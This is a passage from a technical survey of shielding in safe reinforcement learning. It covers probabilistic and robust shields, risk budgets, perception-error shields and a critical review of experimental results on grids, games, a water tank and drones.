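*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a better rule could avoid the trade-off. It first shows that a popular kind of probabilistic shield guarantees nothing about the total risk. This kind of shield blocks an action if its risk exceeds that of the safest action by more than a set factor. In the paper's example, the agent faces an unavoidable 10% risk at the end and can accept an extra 10% at each of two earlier steps. Accepting either extra risk alone raises the total to 19%. A shield that tolerates a doubling therefore allows both, and the total becomes 27.1%, more than double the unavoidable 10%.

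For any risk bound strictly between 0 and 1, there is provably an MDP with only five states in which no shield is both safe and fully permissive. A shield is safe if every policy it shields respects the bound, and fully permissive if it never alters a policy that already does.

The proof for a bound of 0.5 uses an example in which chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability. On each side, the agent can choose a harmless action or one that certainly leads to a bad state. A policy that takes the bad action on only one side fails half the time, which the bound allows, but a policy that takes it on both sides always fails. When the agent goes left and proposes the bad action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done on the right. If the shield allows the bad action on both sides, it is unsafe, and if it blocks the action on either side, it interferes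 with a policy that was within the bound.

The difficulty disappears when the bound is 0, because choices elsewhere no longer matter. The minimal interference of a deterministic shield therefore depends on an absolute guarantee.

Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. Their *optimistic shield* assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every path it did not take. Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest achievable risk from state $s$ and $Q_{\min}(s,d)$ the lowest achievable risk after making choice $d$ there. The shield allows a choice at step $t$ as long as

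$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl(Q_{\min}(s_k,d_{k+1}) - V_{\min}(s_k)\bigr) \;\le\; \nu - V_{\min}(s_0),$$

where $\nu$ is the risk bound and $\Pr(h_k)$ the probability of the path up to step $k$, given the agent's choices.

In the four-step example, the first risky action contributes 0.1, which already equals the bound. A second would add $0.9 \cdot 0.1$ and bring the sum to 0.19, so the shield blocks it. The bound holds in this example because only one path avoids the bad state. In the left–right example, the bad action contributes $0.5 \cdot 1 = 0.5$ on either side, so the shield allows it on both, and the agent may fail every time.

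The *pessimistic shield* assumes the opposite, that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere. It is always safe, but it blocks the bad action on both sides. In the experiments, it allowed the same actions as a shield that permits only the safest ones.

Between these two are *saturated* shields, which are safe and can't allow another policy without becoming unsafe. In the left–right example, such a shield might let the agent take the bad action with probability at most $p$ on the left and at most $1-p$ on the right. Each value of $p$ gives a different shield, and none is more permissive than the others, so someone has to choose $p$. The choice affects how much reward the agent can earn.

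Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists. To approach one, they start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and add observed choices one at a time, keeping each only if the worst policy the expanded shield permits still stays within the bound. The order matters because a useless choice added early can use up allowed risk that a useful one would need later.

The program can also add choices while the agent is running, but only at the end of an episode. If it updated the shield at every step, it could approve the bad action on the left in episodes that go left and on the right in episodes that go right. Each approval would look safe when it was made, yet the resulting behaviour would always fail. Because of the delay, the shield blocks a new choice the first time the agent proposes it, even if the choice is acceptable. Building a permissive shield can also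 require a very large number of recorded choices.

The risk budget described earlier avoids the dilemma because the agent has to divide it among the possible next states before the next state is drawn at random. For instance, the agent might assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right. The shield then has the information that was missing in the proof, but the learner has to choose a division of risk at every step as well as an action.

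### Estimating the probabilities

All these probabilistic shields need transition probabilities, which designers seldom have. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. A deterministic shield can be built from the possible transitions alone, so estimating the probabilities is useful only when that shield is too strict.

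Their program counts how often each action in each state led to each outcome. It computes a shield from these counts, lets the learner continue under it, and recomputes the shield as the counts grow. One of their estimators produces a single probability for each outcome. With a weight $w$ for prior experience, the estimate for an outcome that occurred $n_i$ times is

$$\frac{n_i + w - 1}{\sum_j (n_j + w - 1)}.$$

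If an action has two possible outcomes and the same one occurred in all ten trials, $w = 2$ gives the other a probability of 1/12, whereas $w = 1$ gives it 0. A single number doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is, so other estimators return an interval. One of these is designed so that, with a chosen level of confidence, every interval contains its true probability.

A shield can use either end of a risk interval. Suppose the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the threshold is 20%. A *robust* shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* one uses 10% and allows it. (This is optimism about the environment, whereas the optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues is optimistic about the agent.) The robust shield is safer, but it can block actions the learner needs to try in order to narrow their intervals. The optimistic shield lets the learner gather this information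 by trying actions whose risk may turn out to be above the threshold.

If no action meets the threshold, the shield of Brorholt and colleagues allows every action whose probability of staying safe is within a margin $\kappa$ of the highest. This extends the "safest action" fallback and leaves the learner some choice. The shield also ignores how the agent reached its current state, so risks can add up as in the four-step example, even if the estimates are exact.

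### Guarding against every plausible model

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combine intervals with the risk budget, which does keep track of accumulated risk. They model the environment as a *robust MDP*, in which an adversary chooses the transition probabilities from a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ after each action. The division of the budget $b$ must then hold for every choice the adversary could make:

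$$\sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,b(s') \le b \qquad \text{for every } \mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a).$$

Suppose the agent has a risk budget of 0.2 and a risky action fails with probability 0.1. If the agent knows this probability exactly, it can take the action twice, because the first use leaves a budget of $(0.2-0.1)/0.9 \approx 0.11$. If it knows only that the probability lies between 0.05 and 0.15, it must assume 0.15. The first use then leaves $(0.2-0.15)/0.85 \approx 0.06$, which is too little for a second.

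The shield works on a finite abstraction, while the real environment may have infinitely many states. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that follows the shield stays within the risk bound for every probability in the sets. They also prove that an agent following the shield always has an allowed choice, so it never faces an empty list of choices as in the tank's lost states. Both results require the lowest worst-case risk at the start to be within the bound.

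The sets of possible transition probabilities come from simulator samples, drawn for every state and action before training begins. The bound on risk therefore holds only with a certain confidence, for example 95% confidence that the risk is at most $p$. That confidence must cover all transitions at once. With 1,000 transitions, each interval may be wrong with a probability of only 0.00005, so it has to be wider. If an outcome never occurred in 20,000 samples, the upper bound on its probability would then be about 1 in 1,900, instead of 1 in 5,400 for a single interval.

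Ignoring the uncertainty often earns more reward, but when Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested a shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact, it frequently missed the required safety level with small and moderate samples. Their own shield, which accounts for the uncertainty, met that level but was so cautious with few samples that rewards suffered. Their method also moves the danger of exploration into the simulator, so it can't help where the only way to learn what an action does is to try it for real.

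### When the state is misread

A shield with a perfect model can still fail if it receives the wrong label for the current state. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) studies systems in which a neural network identifies the state from camera images or other sensor data. The paper assumes that the designer knows exactly how the system moves but must estimate how often the network is wrong.

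The method starts with an ordinary shield for an agent that always knows the true state. From labelled data, it derives an interval for the probability of each network output in each true state. During operation, a program keeps a set of *beliefs*, which are probability distributions over the true state that are consistent with the actions and outputs so far. The program allows an action if, under every belief in this set, the probability that the ordinary shield would allow it is at least a chosen threshold.

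Suppose a camera reads the tank's gauge, the valve has been closed for some time and the level is either 93 or 94 litres. The ordinary shield allows the valve to open only at 93. The camera confuses the two levels in 1% to 3% of cases, and it now reports 93. If both levels were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the level is really 94 is at most 3%, so a shield with a 95% requirement lets the valve open. If earlier readings had made 94 litres 90% likely, the worst case is

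$$\frac{0.9 \cdot 0.03}{0.9 \cdot 0.03 + 0.1 \cdot 0.97} \approx 22\%,$$

and the shield blocks the action although the camera's report is the same.

Carr and colleagues' absolute version of this idea records only which outputs are possible in each state. It would block opening in both cases, because a report of 93 never rules out 94. Scarbro and Mangal acknowledge that this approach is sound but find that it can be too conservative to use, since a neural network can occasionally make almost any mistake.

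The guarantee covers a limited number of steps and holds with high probability over the data used to estimate the errors. The probability requirement applies to each action separately, so with a 95% threshold, the chance of taking at least one action that the ordinary shield would have blocked can reach 50% over ten decisions. Because each state has its own error rates, the intervals for those rates remain valid if the agent visits some states more often than they appear in the data. The intervals fail if fog or a dirty lens pushes the error rates outside them.

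Computing the exact set of beliefs is intractable, so the program computes a larger set that contains it, which makes the shield more cautious. Even this was feasible only for the smaller of Scarbro and Mangal's models. A version that follows only a sample of beliefs needs less computation and handles larger models, but it may miss the belief that matters, and they claim no such guarantee for it.

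### Learning how to recover

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) replaces the precomputed winning region with a *backup policy* that learns to minimise the probability of ever breaking the safety rule. A separate reward policy learns to earn reward. At step $t$, the shield accepts the reward policy's action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below a threshold $\epsilon_t$. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The method handles *regular* safety properties, whose violations a finite automaton can recognise, so it covers every rule that a safety automaton can express.

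Goodall and Belardinelli control accumulated risk by requiring the thresholds to sum to at most the overall bound $\epsilon$. An accepted action leaves a future risk below $\epsilon_t$ under the backup policy, and a backup action leaves the expected risk unchanged. The total risk is therefore at most the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the thresholds. If that initial risk is zero, the total is at most $\epsilon$.

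This is simpler than a budget that depends on what the agent has done, but it leaves some of the permitted risk unused. In the four-step example, dividing 0.1 equally gives a threshold of 0.025 per step. The shield then blocks the risky action every time, although taking it once would have been acceptable. For a run that never ends, the thresholds have to shrink towards zero. If each is half the one before, starting at 0.05, the eleventh is below 0.00005.

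The strength of the guarantee depends on what the designer knows. With exact transition probabilities, it holds from the start of training. If the program estimates the probabilities from experience, it checks a limited number of steps ahead and the guarantee becomes statistical. Without a model, the program learns the risk of each action directly, and Goodall and Belardinelli prove that these estimates converge. Until then, the shield may accept actions that are too dangerous, and the learner learns which actions these are by breaking the rule.

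## What the experiments show

If a simulator behaves as its abstraction describes, the safety proof already implies that the shielded agent will never break the rule. A test without violations then mainly confirms that the shield's code is correct. Experiments can also measure how fast a shielded learner improves and how much reward it loses because of the shield, neither of which the proofs establish.

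### The first tests

In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the game *Seaquest* and the hot-water tank. For each task, they compared the reward per episode with and without a shield:

| Task | Learner | Time to compute the shield | Learning with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid | Q-learning | 2 seconds | faster |
| 15×9 grid | Q-learning | 0.6 seconds | faster, but only one version found the best path |
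| Car | deep Q-network | 2 seconds | faster |
| *Seaquest* | deep Q-network | not stated | unchanged |
| Water tank | Q-learning and SARSA | under 1 second | faster, with the same final result |

(A deep Q-network is a neural network that takes the place of the Q-table.)

On the 9×9 grid, a robot has to visit several coloured regions in a fixed order, without hitting a wall or staying too long on one of four bombs. It gets a reward for completing the tour and a penalty for breaking a rule. The 15×9 grid has two coloured regions and a second robot that circles the centre. Alshiekh and colleagues describe the abstractions of both grids as precise, so these shields should block only moves that risk breaking a rule.

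On the smaller grid, the shielded robot learned faster than the unshielded one, but both eventually reached the same maximum reward, except when the unshielded robot was trained with very large penalties. On the larger grid, Alshiekh and colleagues compared four shielded learners, which differed in whether they submitted one action or a ranking of three, and in whether they were penalized when the shield replaced a proposal. Only the learner with three ranked actions and no penalty found the best path.

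According to the convergence argument, the learner with one action and no penalty should have found it too, provided that the learner credited replaced proposals with the reward of the executed action. But the argument guarantees convergence only in the limit, and this learner probably trained for too short a time or explored too little.

### Four updates in one step

In the grid experiments, the shielded learner can make more updates per step than the unshielded one, a flaw that makes its faster learning hard to interpret. Suppose the robot is in a dead end with walls to the north, east and south, and proposes those three moves in that order of preference. All three are unsafe, so the shield sends the robot west. The learner can then update four table entries from this one step, three for the proposed moves and one for the executed move. An unshielded learner updates one entry per step and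 would have to hit all three walls to learn as much about them.

Alshiekh and colleagues mention these additional updates themselves. Whenever the learner picks an unsafe action, it updates at least two entries if it submits one action, and up to four if it submits three. Some of the faster learning may therefore come from the extra updates per step, and a shield that only prevented accidents would not produce that part of the speedup.

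The results on the larger grid support this suspicion. A learner that ranks three actions is no safer than one that ranks a single action, because the shield blocks the same moves for both, but only the learner with three found the best path. Besides making more updates, however, that learner more often executes its own second or third choice instead of a replacement picked by the shield. Separating these effects would require a shielded learner that updates only the entry for the executed move, and Alshiekh and colleagues report no such run for the grids.

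The flaw could also affect the tank experiment. The wear rule permits only one valve setting for two seconds after each switch, and a learner that is still exploring will often propose the other. If it updates the entries for both settings each time, it makes nearly twice as many updates during these steps as an unshielded learner.

### The car, the submarine and the tank

The simulated car drives clockwise around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. In each step, it moves 3 pixels and can turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The network receives the car's position and heading, while the shield receives only which sides of the car are less than 60 pixels from a wall. A car heading straight for a wall needs 12 steps to turn parallel to it and gets less than 25 pixels closer in that time, so this coarse warning comes early enough on an open stretch.

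The shielded car never crashed and learned faster. The unshielded car also improved but was still crashing at the end. Each crash brought a penalty and a restart, so the unshielded car probably had less practice on the later parts of the circuit. In 2019, Carl Hildebrandt reproduced this experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues for a machine-learning course at the University of Virginia. His slides show his curves next to the original ones but contain no statistics, so they support the result only weakly.

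In *Seaquest*, the shield enforced two rules. The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and it was not allowed to surface with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The shielded player never broke either rule, but its score developed much like the unshielded player's. This is probably because the rules cover only a small part of the game. The player also has to avoid or destroy other objects in the water, which the shield does not help with.

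For the tank, Alshiekh and colleagues made energy use depend only on the water level and gave it several local minima, so a learner can settle at a level that uses less energy than neighbouring levels but not the least overall. Q-learning and SARSA both found an optimal policy with and without a shield, so the shield evidently did not exclude the best policy in this tank. Both algorithms needed much less time with the shield.

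### A shield during training or only afterwards

In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues compared adding a shield to a finished policy with training under the shield from the start and with using penalties alone. They tested the bouncing ball, the voltage converter, the oil pump and two other simulated systems. In the first, a random walk, the agent must cross a finishing line before time runs out, choosing between slow steps and fast steps that reduce its reward more. In the second, a cruise control must follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. The researchers built the shields by sampling, so the evidence for their safety was statistical.

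Brorholt and colleagues set the penalty for a violation during training at 0, 10, 100 or 1,000. They trained ten agents at each setting, tested each one in 1,000 runs, and left the penalty out of the reported cost.

Without a shield, agents with low penalties had the lowest costs of all, but they broke the safety rules. Higher penalties made violations rarer but did not eliminate them. In the ball example, each hit adds 1 to the agent's cost, and letting the ball come to rest adds 1,000. The learned policy hit the ball about 48 times in two minutes and was still unsafe.

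Among the shielded agents, those that had trained with the shield did better than those that received it afterwards. For the cruise control, Brorholt and colleagues also tried several ways of choosing the replacement when the late shield blocks an action:

| When the shield was added | How it chose a replacement | Average cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (the agent chose among safe actions) | 6,912 | – |
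| After training | at random | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| After training | to keep interventions rare | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| After training | to keep the cost low | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| After training | by the agent's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |

With random replacements, adding the shield late made the cost 65% higher than training with it. Even the best choice of replacements, which took 4,000 further episodes to learn, left the cost 56% higher. (The paper lists the cost under the agent's own preference as 1.1% lower than with random replacements, but by its own figures it is 1.1% higher.)

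The tank example shows why the order matters. Suppose energy costs 1 per second at 98 litres or more, 5 between 60 and 98 litres, and 2 between 40 and 60. An agent trained without a shield and with a small penalty may learn to hold the level at 98 litres by switching the valve every second or two, which breaks the wear rule.

If the designer now adds the shield, the level swings between 93 and about 98 litres, as in the earlier example of a learner that always proposes *open*. The level is below 98 litres most of the time, so the average cost is more than 4 per second. An agent that trains with the shield encounters this cost during training and can learn to keep the level at around 50 litres, where the cost is 2 per second.

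An agent trained without a shield thus learns a policy for a system in which every action is allowed. A shield added afterwards replaces individual actions but doesn't adjust the rest of the policy. Brorholt and colleagues similarly explain that the unshielded agent may have learned a strategy that contradicts the shield. In the ball experiment, training with the shield also converged faster, and the resulting policy was simpler because the agent had not explored the unsafe states.

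The exact figures come from one system, with 12,000 training episodes and a penalty of 10. An agent trained with a higher penalty might contradict the shield less often and lose less when the designer adds it. But Brorholt and colleagues report similar tendencies in all five systems, which makes this the best-supported practical result of the experiments described here.

### Two drone deliveries

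Könighofer and colleagues included two small studies in their 2025 review. In both, a simulated drone with a preemptive shield has to deliver a package on a grid. The drone learns by proximal policy optimization with action masking, using default settings.

This design avoids the flaw of the 2017 grid experiments. The learner samples one of the allowed moves and learns from that move, so it gets no additional updates for blocked moves. If it still learns faster than without a shield, additional updates can't be the reason.

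In one study by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone shares a grid with another drone. The shield is deterministic and assumes that the other drone is trying to cause a collision. In results averaged over five runs and plotted for 120,000 time steps, the shielded drone had no collisions and converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded drone took. The unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but it collided many times during training.

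They explain that evading the other drone is the hard part of this task and that the shield handles it, so the learner only has to find its way to the destination. A shield would presumably help less in a task where it doesn't handle the hard part, which fits the *Seaquest* result.

Könighofer and colleagues also write that shields save the most training experience when rewards are sparse. Suppose a drone needs 20 steps to reach its destination and earns nothing before it arrives. If an inexperienced agent has a 10% risk of crashing at each step, only $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, of its attempts last 20 steps. The other 88% end before the agent can discover the reward. With a shield that prevents every crash, all attempts last long enough.

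The other study used the windy grid described earlier to measure what an agent loses when its shield forbids all risk. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and allowed a risk of 0, 3% or 5%. A shield with a threshold of 0 works like a deterministic one, provided that every unavoidable crash happens within 20 steps.

The drone took a detour under the zero-risk shield and collected less reward than under the other two shields. With either of those two, it flew slightly further from the walls, learned faster and collected more reward than it did without a shield. A lower threshold also led to fewer violations during the 400,000 training steps.

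Whether a detour lowers the reward depends partly on the penalty for a crash. Suppose the reward for a delivery is 1, the penalty for a crash is 1, and the penalty for each step is 0.01. A route with a total crash risk of 3% then has an average reward of 0.94 before the step penalties, so a safe detour lowers the average reward if it adds more than six steps. If the crash penalty were 100, the detour could add up to 303 steps without lowering the average reward. The lower reward in the windy study therefore depends on the particular rewards and penalties used, and doesn't prove that the zero-risk shield was the wrong choice for a real drone.

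### Lava and a patrolling opponent

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* reports two further tests from 2026, again with proximal policy optimization and five runs per setting. Both use an extended version of MiniGrid, a popular collection of grid worlds for reinforcement learning.

In the first experiment, an agent crosses slippery tiles next to a lake of lava. It has a 10% chance of slipping north or south, depending on how the tile slopes. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and falling into the lava gives a reward of −1. The shields were probabilistic, with thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. With either shield, the agent earned a high reward early in training and fell into the lava only a few times.

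The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Such failures are hard to see in the average reward. An agent that falls in once in 20 attempts and otherwise reaches the goal still averages 0.9 out of a possible 1.

In the second test, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an opponent. It earned 1 for reaching the goal, lost 1 if caught and lost 0.01 per step. The shield allowed no risk. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never found a good way to avoid the opponent, and its reward stayed low.

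This opponent follows a fixed patrol route, but the abstraction used to build the shield allows it to make any available move. The shield therefore probably blocks some of the agent's moves that would have been harmless against the real patrol. The agent still learned well. The experiment doesn't show how much reward the agent lost to these extra restrictions, because it doesn't compare the agent with the best policy against the actual patrol.

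The unshielded agent's result differs from that in the drone study, where the unshielded learner also faced a moving opponent but eventually caught up. Even with the same kind of learner, a shield can determine whether the agent learns at all in one task and only save time in a similar one. Such results therefore don't support a general figure for the speed-up.

### Small tasks and known models

All these experiments ran in simulation, and in most of them the designers knew exactly how the simulated world worked. In the MiniGrid study, the shield's model matched the environment by construction. In *Seaquest*, the shield read its inputs directly from the simulator's internal state. None of the experiments involved estimating the maximum outflow of a real tank or relying on a faulty gauge. They therefore hardly test the assumptions behind the safety proof.

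The experiments also used few runs. Brorholt and colleagues repeated their training ten times, while the drone and MiniGrid studies used five runs. Alshiekh and colleagues don't say how often they repeated theirs. Five runs can reveal a large difference, such as an agent that never learns to avoid its opponent, but they are too few to estimate a modest gain in speed well.

The unshielded learners may have been weak baselines. The drone studies used default settings, and tuning the learner or trying several penalties might have improved the unshielded results. Only Brorholt and colleagues systematically varied the penalty. Tuning also can't make up for the knowledge of the environment built into the shields, which the unshielded learners had to acquire through trial and error. The comparison is fair for a designer who already has an abstraction and is deciding whether to use it, but it leaves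 out the work of writing one.

Bettina Könighofer co-wrote the 2017 paper, the 2025 review and the 2026 MiniGrid study, so much of the evidence comes from people who develop shields. In a separate line of research, Brorholt and colleagues at Aalborg University also found that shielded training produces good policies.

Shields have seen limited use outside these research groups. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to the lack of convenient software and the expertise needed to write a model. The paper's own program removes some of the programming work, but it lists every state of the model individually, so it can handle only small state spaces. Könighofer and colleagues report that researchers first applied shields to computer games and have only recently moved on to robotics and autonomous driving, applications they call first steps.
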